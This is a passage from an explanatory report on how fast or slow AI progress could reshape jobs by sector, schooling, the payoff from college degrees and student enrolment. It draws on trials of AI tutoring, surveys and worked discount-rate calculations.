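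Manufacturing jobs could keep disappearing even if AI stalled, because factories were automating long before language models existed. Factories also suit robots because engineers control the layout and many movements repeat exactly. Language models may first affect purchasing, scheduling and design, where the output is digital.

Construction workers face less immediate risk. Building sites change every day, and a plumber repairing an old house may not know where the pipes run until the wall is open. AI is likely to affect architects' drawings and permit applications much sooner. High interest rates could easily cancel any extra demand for builders that this creates.

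Personal care is likely to be among the last sectors to lose jobs. A carer might lift someone out of bed, notice that they have stopped eating and persuade them to take their medicine. The physical work is hard to automate, and many people would want a human carer even if a machine could do everything.

### What if robots advance quickly too?

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, displaced office workers move into manual and care jobs. Robots would change the order in which workers are affected mainly by threatening those jobs. Barr's rapid scenario includes capable robots, which leaves far fewer kinds of work safe.

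Factories and warehouses would probably change first because companies can design them around robots. Building sites and private homes would come later because a robot would have to handle different rooms, objects and people. People are likely to keep doing repairs for longer than new construction, since a builder can standardise new houses but not old ones.

Robots would still spread more slowly than software because factories have to build them. If ten million jobs each needed one robot, and factories made 500,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would reach ten million during the fifth year. A company with enough computing power could start ten million copies of a program much sooner. Even in a fast takeoff, AI would probably affect manual workers a few years later than office workers.

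This delay could shrink if AI greatly speeds up robotics research and factory construction. It could also be longer than the example suggests, because one robot may not replace a whole worker, and regulators might require years of testing before letting robots work near children or patients.

### Sectors by scenario

The table splits the rapid scenario by whether robots lag behind. A dagger (†) marks entries that come from a source, and the rest are inferences from the conditions above. The gradual column uses the payroll findings and the economists' overall forecasts for 2030. Barr gives no results by sector for the stalled scenario, so that whole column is inferred.

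| Sector | Gradual | Rapid, robots lag | Rapid, capable robots | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fewer beginners, more experienced staff† | Experienced staff lose jobs too | Same as when robots lag | Hiring of beginners partly recovers |
| Customer service | Fewer beginners† | AI handles nearly all remote contact | Face-to-face service also shrinks | AI answers simple questions |
| Office work | Clerical jobs decline† | Large losses within a few years | Same as when robots lag | Slow decline continues |
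| Law and finance | Fewer trainees and assistants | Many qualified staff lose jobs, some remain to approve work | Same as when robots lag | Faster drafting, few job losses |
| Health care | More health professionals† | Office jobs go, hands-on jobs remain | Some hands-on jobs go too | Growth continues |
| Teaching | AI mostly helps teachers | Online tutors lose work, classroom jobs last longer | Little further change | Little change |
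| Transport | Office jobs shrink before driving jobs | Driving jobs mostly remain | Many driving jobs disappear† | Drivers keep most jobs |
| Manufacturing | Fewer machine operators and assemblers† | Design and planning jobs shrink fastest | Many factory jobs disappear† | Older automation continues |
| Construction | Faster planning, little change on site | More demand for builders† | Repetitive work goes first, repairs last | Interest rates matter more than AI |
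| Care | More jobs† | More demand for carers† | Care and services employ a larger share of workers† | More jobs as the population ages |

The length of the delay between automating office work and automating manual work matters a great deal to anyone who changes occupation. Suppose an accounts clerk loses a job in 2028 at the age of 45 and spends a year training to drive a truck. If driverless trucks become common in 2045, the clerk can drive for about 16 years, almost until retirement. If they become common in 2032, the clerk can drive for only three years before having to start again at 49, along with many other drivers.

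## How fast can schools and universities change?

Schools have to decide what to teach long before their students look for work. A child who starts school at five in 2026 won't look for full-time work until about 2040, whereas a clerk who loses a job can see which jobs remain before choosing a new one. Students have already started using AI on their own, but national curricula and public examinations take years to change. In a fast takeoff, AI could go from helping with homework to doing nearly all office work before a revised curriculum reached the classroom.

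### Students moved first

In the UK, the share of full-time undergraduates who use AI rose from 66% to 92% and then 95% over three annual surveys. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier.

American school pupils are catching up in their use of AI. *More Students Use AI for Homework*, a RAND report by Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), shows that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, mainly because of the younger ones. In a survey of 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026, Laura Zimmermann of the Youth AI Safety Institute found that seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% used it to get an answer and 77% for other help, such as brainstorming or checking their work.

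Many schools have yet to set rules on AI. Only about a third of the middle and high school students in RAND's survey reported a schoolwide rule on using it for homework, according to K-12 Dive. Among the students, 67% thought that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, eSchool News (2026) reported.

Universities have moved faster than their reputation suggests. The share of UK undergraduates whose institution gives them AI tools rose from 9% to 23% to 38% over the three surveys. In the latest, 65% agreed that their assessment had changed a lot because of AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Teaching about AI lags behind. Although 68% of students thought AI skills were essential, only 48% felt staff were helping them develop those skills for their careers. These are students' impressions, and first-year students have little earlier experience of university by which to judge change.

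### Why do some changes take weeks and others years?

A single teacher can change a course almost at once. In *Two things I did on AI this month*, Bryan Alexander (2026) describes dropping an elaborate plan for a Georgetown University seminar on AI, partly because he worried that it would have gaps by October and might collapse by December. The six students now choose the topics as they go.

School districts can also change their rules quickly. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it the next month. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

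Changes that many people have to agree on take much longer. A new university course usually has to pass several committees, which can take most of a year, and a new degree needs another three or four years to produce its first graduates. England began reviewing its national curriculum in July 2024 and planned to start teaching the new version in September 2028.

Examinations add further delay. Suppose an exam board publishes new requirements in September 2027, schools start teaching them a year later, and the course lasts two years. The first pupils would sit the exam in summer 2030. Some of this delay is deliberate, because pupils need to know what an exam will cover, publishers have to write textbooks, and employers want grades to mean the same thing at every school.

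AI companies update their models much faster than England revises its curriculum. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 in May 2026 to version 3.8 in September, and that its score on a test of computer tasks rose from 76% to 89%. England's curriculum revision will take about twelve times as long as that update did.

Education can change quickly in an emergency, but hurried changes don't always last. During the pandemic, many UK universities replaced in-person exams with 24-hour take-home exams, often open-book. Some kept this format afterwards, but Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that AI may since have pushed more of them back to traditional exams.

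### What have trials of AI in learning found?

Researchers usually measure learning gains in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

The best-known warning comes from a maths trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups over four 90-minute practice sessions. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

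Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but it didn't produce a clear gain in learning despite the higher practice scores. Teachers who looked only at practice scores would have misjudged both tools.

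But ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test they took immediately afterwards without it. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that result was marginally significant.

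How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Some had it write their essays, which graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. When the same students wrote unaided a week later, that advantage was gone. They made up only 9% of AI users and chose how to use it, so this is weak evidence that their way of using AI caused these results.

Contractor and Reyes also kept study time about equal, whereas a pupil doing homework can stop after getting the answers from AI in ten minutes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses records from the online maths platform ALEKS, links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less knowledge gained from them.

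Results have been better when teachers decide how AI fits into lessons. In 2024 the World Bank ran a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria, in which teachers guided pupils in using Microsoft Copilot. Contractor and Reyes estimated that the 759 pupils gained 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 in the regular school exam. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra teaching.

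Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a fairer comparison in Sierra Leone. The comparison covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms, half of which used Google's Gemini in about half their normal lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the pupils' tests.

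In the largest university trial, instructors designed the AI tools themselves, building practice tutors, simulated business meetings and guides to the course material. Li, Bray and colleagues randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026). The trial enrolled 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis.

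Classes that used these tools gained 0.26 standard deviations on exams taken without AI (plausible range 0.02 to 0.51). The comparison students could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the gain probably reflects what the instructors added. Course evaluations didn't improve, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

AI can also help human tutors. In a 2024 trial of Stanford University's Tutor CoPilot, 900 tutors taught about 1,800 pupils, and some tutors received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to say next. Their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than the other tutors' pupils, and the gain was nine points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

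Northcutt and colleagues compared AI tutors with human ones in summer 2026. Their 2,383 participants took a practice test for the GRE, an exam for entry to postgraduate study, and then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, AI and human tutors did equally well, though the study couldn't establish this for the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, compared with $75 for a human tutor.

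Northcutt and colleagues, who work for the company Handshake AI, tested students immediately after a single hour, so their results don't show that AI could replace a teacher for a year. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (SD) across 14 earlier experiments on AI and learning. The median for educational programmes in general is about 0.10 SD.

### Do the results go out of date?

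Most of these trials used models that companies had already replaced by the end of 2026:

| Trial | AI used | When it ran | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, maths | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024 |
| Tutor CoPilot | GPT-4 | Spring 2024 | October 2024 |
| Nigeria, English | Microsoft Copilot | Summer 2024 | January 2025 |
| Sierra Leone, maths | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | October to December 2025 | May 2026 |
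| 19 universities | Chosen by instructors | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | November 2026 |
| StudentBench | 13 AI tutors | Summer 2026 | September 2026 |

By the time a journal published the Turkish trial in mid-2025, OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model six weeks into the trial.

Findings about one model can still apply to later ones, though. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier studies, finds no significant difference between the effects of GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. This may be because the coursework rarely needed more than GPT-3.5 could do. The warning from Turkey should also apply to better models, since a pupil who copies a better answer still hasn't worked it out. The findings would be less useful if AI could do something new, such as complete a whole online course for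 a student or follow a pupil's difficulties over several years.

The speed of takeoff determines how often studies of AI tools are out of date by the time they are published. Suppose it takes three years to recruit schools, test a tool for a school year and publish the results. If AI progresses steadily from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them over 20 years, it gains about 12 percentage points during the study. If that progress takes only three years, the takeoff is over by the time the results appear.

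Shorter trials help a good deal. The Sierra Leone team registered its trial in September 2025 and reported results eight months later. In that time, AI would gain about three points in the 20-year takeoff and 18 in the three-year one. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes small, rapid randomised trials led by practitioners and tries this on Medly, an AI tutor for science exams in British schools. A short trial can't show whether gains last for years, but in a fast takeoff nobody could wait that long to find out.

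### Assessment, teaching and the curriculum

In a slow takeoff, schools and universities could keep adjusting which assessments allow AI. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend having some that allow it and some that don't, so that students practise writing their own essays and also learn to work with AI. In a fast takeoff, a rule that permitted one kind of help could become meaningless within a term. Supervised exams without AI would still show what a student knows, however good the models became, but not whether that knowledge was still useful.

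Teachers will probably affect how quickly pupils benefit from better AI tutors. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools often stays around 5%. In their trial, where teachers built Gemini into lessons, 69% of pupils used it for at least 12 hours. Even if an excellent tutor appeared suddenly, it might therefore do little for unmotivated pupils unless a teacher made it part of the school day.

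Training teachers to use a particular tool need not take long. Teachers in Sierra Leone had only five or six hours of training. Repeating it every few months would be harder. Teachers also have to recognise when AI is giving students false confidence. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had AI but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had both did best.

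A fast takeoff would disrupt the curriculum most. A four-year curriculum revision can work if AI gains four percentage points a year, because the world at the end still resembles the one the planners had in mind. If the whole takeoff lasts three years, it could begin and end within one revision. Governments could prescribe less detail and let teachers update their courses every term, but grades from different schools would then be harder to compare.

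### Childcare and company

Schools also look after children while their parents work, give them other children to be with and provide meals for many of them. A better chatbot would do none of this, so the school day could stay about the same length even if AI took over most of the explaining. Primary schools would probably change less than universities, whose students don't need looking after.

In a slow takeoff, schools could gradually spend less time on explanation and more on projects, sport and discussion. A fast takeoff that put many parents out of work would reduce the need for childcare. But it could also make schools more important, because children whose families had suddenly lost an income might depend on them for meals, routine and adults who notice when something is wrong.

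AI's effect on students' social lives is less clear. Among UK undergraduates, 21% felt less lonely because of AI and 20% felt more lonely. Some complained that it encouraged people to study alone, while others liked finishing their work sooner and seeing friends.

### Should schools adopt AI quickly?

In September 2026, America's two largest school districts decided to slow students' use of AI. New York City banned AI for students through eighth grade (about age 14) for the school year (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). Los Angeles mainly restricts generative AI on district-owned devices.

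The Turkish trial supports their caution, and a child who learns little for a year can't easily repeat that year. *Technology Officers Navigating 'Age of Perpetual Change'* (Palmer, 2026) describes colleges buying AI learning tools despite "nearly nonexistent independent research" showing that they work widely. Li and colleagues' trial, published a month later, tested tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, so it doesn't show that a product bought for a whole college would help.

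The main argument against a ban is that pupils can still use AI at home, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. A school ban could therefore prevent the guided use that has done well in trials while leaving pupils free to copy answers in the evening. This argument is strong for teenagers but weaker for young children. Apart from some pupils in Tutor CoPilot, the trials described here involved secondary pupils and adults, so they offer little reason to hurry AI into primary schools.

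Delay can also favour students who already have advantages. In the UK, 59% of undergraduates from better-off households used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of the rest, and the gaps were similar for coding and data analysis. Universities might narrow these gaps by providing free tools, but the Sierra Leone results suggest that students with equal access may still benefit unequally.

Universities mostly let individual instructors decide whether and how students may use AI. In *AI is remaking the workforce faster than universities can decide how* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a first-year student at North Carolina State University who expects to graduate in 2030 says most of her classes banned AI. An introductory programming course there let students use it if they handed in their prompts and the AI's replies. These differences confuse students, but they also let instructors learn from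 one another before a university commits to one approach.

Some countries have moved much faster. Estonia announced its AI Leap programme in February 2025 and launched it that September, with plans to reach 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, hundreds of teachers already have AI tools for preparing and giving lessons. A country with few maths teachers has more to gain from an imperfect AI tutor than one where most pupils already have a good teacher.

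Earlier classroom technologies give reason to doubt the boldest promises about AI. In 1913 Thomas Edison predicted that film would completely change the school system within ten years. More recently, Contractor and Reyes note that giving pupils computers and internet access hasn't consistently raised their achievement. Programs that adapt practice to each pupil's level have done better, especially in maths. AI can work like either of these, depending on how pupils use it. Schools could leave film projectors unused, but pupils carry AI on their phones.

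If takeoff is slow, a school loses little by waiting a year for better evidence, because the tool that was tested will still resemble the one on sale. If takeoff is fast, the evidence becomes less useful sooner, but so do the tools a school buys. Short contracts and small trials suit both cases because they let a school drop a tool that fails or becomes outdated.

A dispute with Google shows how hard it can be to drop a tool. In November 2026, Google announced that students using its classroom software could use its search engine only if their school system also opted in to AI. Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that run Google's software, are in about 80% of American classrooms. On 1 December, parents from eight states sued the company in federal court in Texas, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). They are seeking an order to "eliminate" Gemini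 from Google's education products and are not asking for money.

Google replied that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and builds tools to support learning. It has also said that it can't remove AI from its search products. If so, a school that wants to stop using Gemini may also have to find another search engine, and some schools are already looking for one.

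## Is a long education still worth it if AI advances quickly?

A student pays for a degree over a few years and collects most of the benefit over the next four decades. This was usually worthwhile in the twentieth century, because technology raised the demand for educated workers faster than universities could supply them. Economists call this the race between education and technology (Korinek, 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*). A fast takeoff could end that benefit soon after graduation, or even before it.

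### What is a degree worth if the payoff might end?

Suppose a course takes *T* years and then raises a graduate's pay by *P* dollars a year. Money that arrives later is worth less, so economists shrink it by a discount rate, *r*. Suppose also that each year there is a chance *h* that the extra pay disappears for good. Over a long career, the extra pay is worth about this much on the day the course starts:

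*P* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*) / (*r* + *h*)

The exponential discounts the premium for the wait until graduation, and dividing by *r* + *h* adds up its value over the years after that. The risk of losing the premium has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The formula also covers gradual decline, since a premium that shrinks by 5% a year is worth the same as one with a 5% chance of vanishing each year.

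In 2024, Americans aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree earned a median of $70,770, compared with $40,270 for those with only a high school diploma, a gap of $30,500, according to Michigan Future's *Recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026). The gap is larger among older workers. For all full-time workers aged 25 and over, it was $774 a week in the second quarter of 2026, or about $40,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment*.

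The largest cost of a degree is often the pay a student gives up. A tenth of full-time workers with only a high school diploma earn less than $604 a week, or about $31,000 a year, which is a reasonable guess for a school leaver. With an assumed $12,000 a year for tuition and books, a degree costs $43,000 a year. Four years of that come to about $156,000 at a discount rate of 5%. The formula then gives these results:

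| Yearly chance of losing the premium (*h*) | Average time until the loss | Value of the premium | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | $499,000 | +$343,000 |
| 5% | 20 years | $204,000 | +$48,000 |
| 20% | 5 years | $45,000 | −$111,000 |

The degree breaks even at a yearly risk of about 7%. The formula treats careers as endless, which adds about $58,000 to the top figure and hardly affects the others. Without any risk, these inputs imply a return of about 14% a year, close to the 12.5% that Abel and Deitz (2025) estimated for the typical graduate in *Is College Still Worth It?*

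The New York Fed (2026) cautions that part of the earnings gap between graduates and non-graduates could reflect differences other than the degree. If the degree itself accounts for two thirds of the gap, the break-even risk drops to about 4%. Abel and Deitz also found that college might not pay off for at least a quarter of graduates, even before accounting for AI. *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) gives expensive colleges and degrees that take five or six years as common reasons.

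For students who have nearly finished, finishing is usually worth it, because they can't get back what they have already spent and only the remaining cost matters. With one year left, that cost is about $42,000, while the premium is worth about $95,000 to them even at a 20% yearly risk.

### Losing the premium without losing the job

Graduates could keep their jobs and still lose most of their wage premium, because it also depends on what other people earn. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive wages in 2030 are 11.5% lower than without AI and other wages are a third higher. Applied to the medians above, those changes would give graduates $62,600 and everyone else $53,800, a premium of $8,800. Even if that premium lasted forever, it would be worth about $145,000, less than the degree costs.

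This calculation exaggerates the effect, because many people without degrees work in offices and would lose pay too. In the substantial scenario, the premium falls by only about 8% under the same calculation.

In a 2024 paper, Korinek considers a case that is worse for everyone, in which AI and robots learn to do all human work. In one scenario this takes five years, and wages start to collapse in the third year. A student who enrolled at the start would still be in class, having spent the last years of good wages studying. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise before they collapse, so a new graduate would have some time to benefit. In a third scenario, rapid automation leaves some tasks to humans. Wages collapse but later recover, which favours people who are able to wait.

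### Could expertise become more valuable?

AI could also raise the return to some kinds of education. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if a task's results are cheap to measure, pay for it will fall towards the cost of computing, however much education the task once required. Work is harder to automate when its goals are unclear or its results take years to appear, and top experts would still have to check AI's work where mistakes are serious. For example, if AI makes bridges much cheaper to design and cities commission three times as many, engineers would have three times as many designs to approve.

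Experts are also useful when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can give its workers practice, which lowers output today but keeps them able to step in when AI fails later. The firm has less reason to do this as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose each failure costs $1 million unless an expert prevents it. The expert is worth up to $1 million a year if AI fails annually, but only $20,000 if it fails once in fifty years. Expertise could therefore be most valuable partway through a takeoff, when firms rely on AI but can't fully trust it. A slow takeoff would prolong that stage and give people more years to benefit from their expertise.

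Credentials could gain value too. Korinek points out that the law requires a human judge, and that regulations reserve many medical and legal services for qualified people, even if they only pass on what an AI recommends. A doctor who can treat twice as many patients with AI's help might earn much more while the law keeps unlicensed competitors out. A change in the law could quickly end that advantage.

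A degree may also make it easier to change jobs. In 2024, 89.8% of graduates aged 25 to 34 were working, compared with 81.2% of people with only a high school diploma. But this flexibility is mostly between office jobs, so it would help much less if AI improved at all of them at once.

### How are students responding?

American students are changing subjects more than they are giving up on college. The table combines the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) with its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026):

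| Change in enrolment from a year earlier | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All students | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Computing, four-year colleges | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate | – | −10.4% |
| Health, undergraduate | +6.0% to +7.1% | +4.3% to +6.2% |
| Master's degrees, all subjects | −1.3% | −3.7% |
| Undergraduate certificates | +10.2% | – |
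| Two-year colleges with a vocational focus | +2.8% | – |

The table has no separate figure for skilled trades, but enrolment at vocational colleges is a rough guide. These colleges gained about 24,000 students in spring 2026, after two years of faster growth. Two-year colleges that mainly prepare students to transfer to a university grew by 5.5%, so there is no sign yet that students are rushing from academic study into the trades. Barshay (2026) observes in *Americans may have soured on college* that opinion has changed more than behaviour.

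Worry about AI is probably one reason for the fall in computing enrolment, but not the only one. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The number of international graduate students fell by 15%, according to Alonso's *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (2026). These reasons fit the fall in graduate computing programmes better than the equally sharp fall at two-year colleges. Some students have also moved to related subjects. Nearly 80,000 students were enrolled in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education*.

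The job market for graduates is worse than before the pandemic but hasn't collapsed. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 3.6% in March 2019, 5.6% in March 2026 and 5.2% in the third quarter, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The share of employed graduates in this age group whose occupations don't usually require a degree rose slightly, to 42.5%. Some of these jobs pay well, but many graduates in them probably get a smaller wage premium from their degree than average.

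*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks at the summer, when new graduates start looking for work and their unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. It finds no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change that conclusion. Students are therefore leaving computing before any clear rise in unemployment among graduates as a whole. They may be reacting to news about programmers in particular, or to the job market they expect when they graduate.

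Mathematicians are an extreme case, because they train for ten years or more before they can hope for a permanent academic job. If the yearly risk of losing the payoff is 5%, there is a 61% chance that it lasts through ten years of training. At a yearly risk of 20%, the chance is 14%. In October 2026, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Of those surveyed, 69.9% felt less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had a few months earlier, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Another 9% felt more likely to stay, and 77% were less motivated to do research, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

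The survey is better evidence of anxiety than of how many people will leave. About 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to. In the main question, respondents said whether their chance of staying had risen or fallen, but not by how much, so a drop from 80% to 75% counted the same as a drop from 80% to 10%. Respondents were volunteers, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. On the other hand, almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results.

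### How following the job market can lead to a glut

Students who choose a subject because it pays well today will look for work several years later, alongside everyone else who chose it for the same reason. Suppose hospitals in a region need 1,000 new nurses a year but colleges train only 800. Pay rises, so 1,300 students enrol. Four years later, 1,300 graduates compete for 1,000 jobs and pay falls. New students then avoid nursing, which leads to another shortage. Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a graph of pay against the number of workers.

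Computing may be a recent example. Enrolment grew rapidly for a decade, and many of those students graduated just as employers were hiring fewer beginners. Health could be next. If health enrolment at four-year colleges kept growing by 6.2% a year, it would be 27% higher after four years. An ageing population may well need all those graduates, but today's shortage doesn't guarantee it. Students who abandon computing could be making the opposite mistake if AI stalls and employers are short of programmers in 2030.

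Colleges can make a glut of workers worse. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner who divides teaching time between two skills and still values each at the wage it earned when AI was less capable. Better AI makes one of the skills easier to teach, so the planner spends more time on it. If AI can also do that work, the skill's wage falls while the college trains more people in it. Programming is a good example, because an AI that can explain code to a beginner can usually write it too.

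A faster takeoff would make today's wages a less reliable guide to what to study. In a 20-year takeoff, some students would choose badly, but later students could learn from their mistakes. In a three-year takeoff, there would be no time for that, and students and displaced office workers might crowd into the same few occupations that still looked safe.

### What should students study?

Korinek gives different advice for before and after AI reaches human level. Before then, the most useful skill is AI literacy, which means knowing what AI can do, how to interpret its output and when a decision needs human judgement. Students would have to keep this knowledge up to date. Afterwards, education would be worthwhile mainly for jobs where people specifically want a human, such as those in therapy, childcare, religion, sport and the arts, and for jobs overseeing AI. There may not be enough of these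 jobs for everyone, and Korinek expects demand for some of them to shrink as people come to trust machines.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends work that is hard to measure, especially the expert checking described above. This is good advice for someone already close to the top of a field, but much riskier for an 18-year-old, who might need fifteen years to get there and would have to find a first job while employers are hiring fewer beginners.

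Many colleges have largely stopped trying to predict which jobs will exist. *Career Prep When No One Knows What's Next* (Flaherty, 2026) describes how they are expanding work placements and the teaching of "durable skills", such as communication, that are useful in many jobs. The case for placements is stronger, because they give students practical experience that AI can't easily get from books. Communication skills may not stay scarce, since AI already writes and talks fluently.

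Skilled trades are the obvious choice if robots lag behind software, but Korinek assumes that robots will catch up soon after AI reaches human level. Nursing is a good choice under most of these views because it requires a licence, physical work and human contact, and students can qualify in a few years. Its main weakness is that students may face more competition, since many others have noticed the same advantages.

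### Education's value apart from pay

Korinek expects AI to reduce the demand for higher education by making cognitive skills less valuable, but thinks education will keep its civic value because people will still need to understand how AI affects society and take part in decisions about it. Universities also help students make friends, grow up and share in a culture. A degree may still bring social status after it stops bringing higher pay.

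Some mathematicians don't think their subject exists mainly to produce results. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so a machine that proves theorems can't replace people studying it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call for a profession that cares less about who proved something first and more about understanding and explaining it. They want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion and oral exams than on published papers alone. This is a good argument for keeping mathematics departments open, but a student can't infer from it how many jobs those departments will have.

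At a 20% yearly risk, the earlier figures show the typical degree costing $111,000 more than it returns in pay. To break even, a student would have to value these other benefits at about $31,000 for each year of study. Some would, but many could get much of the same benefit more cheaply from evening classes, clubs or an AI tutor.

Study could become cheaper after a complete takeoff. If people received an income without working, students would no longer give up $31,000 a year in wages, and the cost in this example would drop from $43,000 to $12,000. More people might then study for its own sake, but governments that pay for universities to strengthen the workforce would have less reason to do so.

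### Long degrees, short courses or waiting?

Longer courses need a much larger premium when the payoff is at risk, because students pay more and start earning it later. The table gives the extra yearly pay needed to break even, if every course costs $43,000 a year:

| Length of course | No risk | 5% yearly risk | 20% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2,200 | $4,600 | $13,500 |
| 2 years | $4,500 | $10,000 | $33,700 |
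| 4 years | $9,500 | $23,300 | $105,900 |
| 8 years | $21,100 | $63,100 | $523,700 |

A typical four-year degree is still a good investment in a slow takeoff, where the risk is near zero, and longer training can pay off in a field with a large earnings premium. Shorter courses aren't always safer. Americans aged 25 to 34 with a two-year associate's degree earned only $6,880 more than those with a high school diploma. That is enough to break even if there is no risk, but not if the risk is 5%. The four-year premium of $30,500 is enough in both cases.

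A 5% risk, which might suit a middling takeoff, makes the choice of course matter much more. An expensive degree with a modest premium no longer pays, and eight years of training pays only in the best-paid professions. (Many doctoral students receive a stipend, which lowers the premium they need.)

If a fast takeoff starts soon, almost no four-year degree will pay for itself through higher earnings. A one-year course could pay for itself if it led directly to a much better job. Apprenticeships look better still, because apprentices earn while they learn and lose little if the trade later disappears. If a fast takeoff doesn't start until the 2040s, a four-year degree could still pay for itself, because someone who graduates in 2030 could have more than a decade of higher earnings first.

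Waiting is most useful when a student expects to learn something important soon. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and the student would find out which after a year of work. Enrolling now gains $48,000 if the risk is 5% and loses $111,000 if it is 20%, an average loss of about $31,000. Waiting a year and enrolling only if the risk turns out to be 5% gives an average gain of about $22,000. But if the student already knows that takeoff will be slow, waiting postpones the premium and costs about $17,000.

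Waiting a year may not settle the question, and some people who postpone college never go. A student who is unsure could instead start at a cheap local college whose credits count towards a full degree, and decide after two years whether to continue.

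## How soon would daily life change?

How soon AI changes life outside work and study depends on what it needs besides software. A new model can help people plan holidays as soon as its developer releases it, because they already own phones. It can't fold their laundry until a factory has built a robot, and any medicine it discovers has to go through clinical trials. Even in a fast takeoff, what people do on screens would probably change years before their homes, streets and hospitals did.

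### Personal use of AI

The share of American adults who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, according to figures cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own survey of 1,908 users in March 2026, 84% used AI to find information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing. About half used it for work.

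AI companies' own records show a similar pattern. Those three purposes account for more than three quarters of consumer messages to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reports that 69% of messages in its consumer app are unrelated to work, as Blank, Schubert and Zhang note in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

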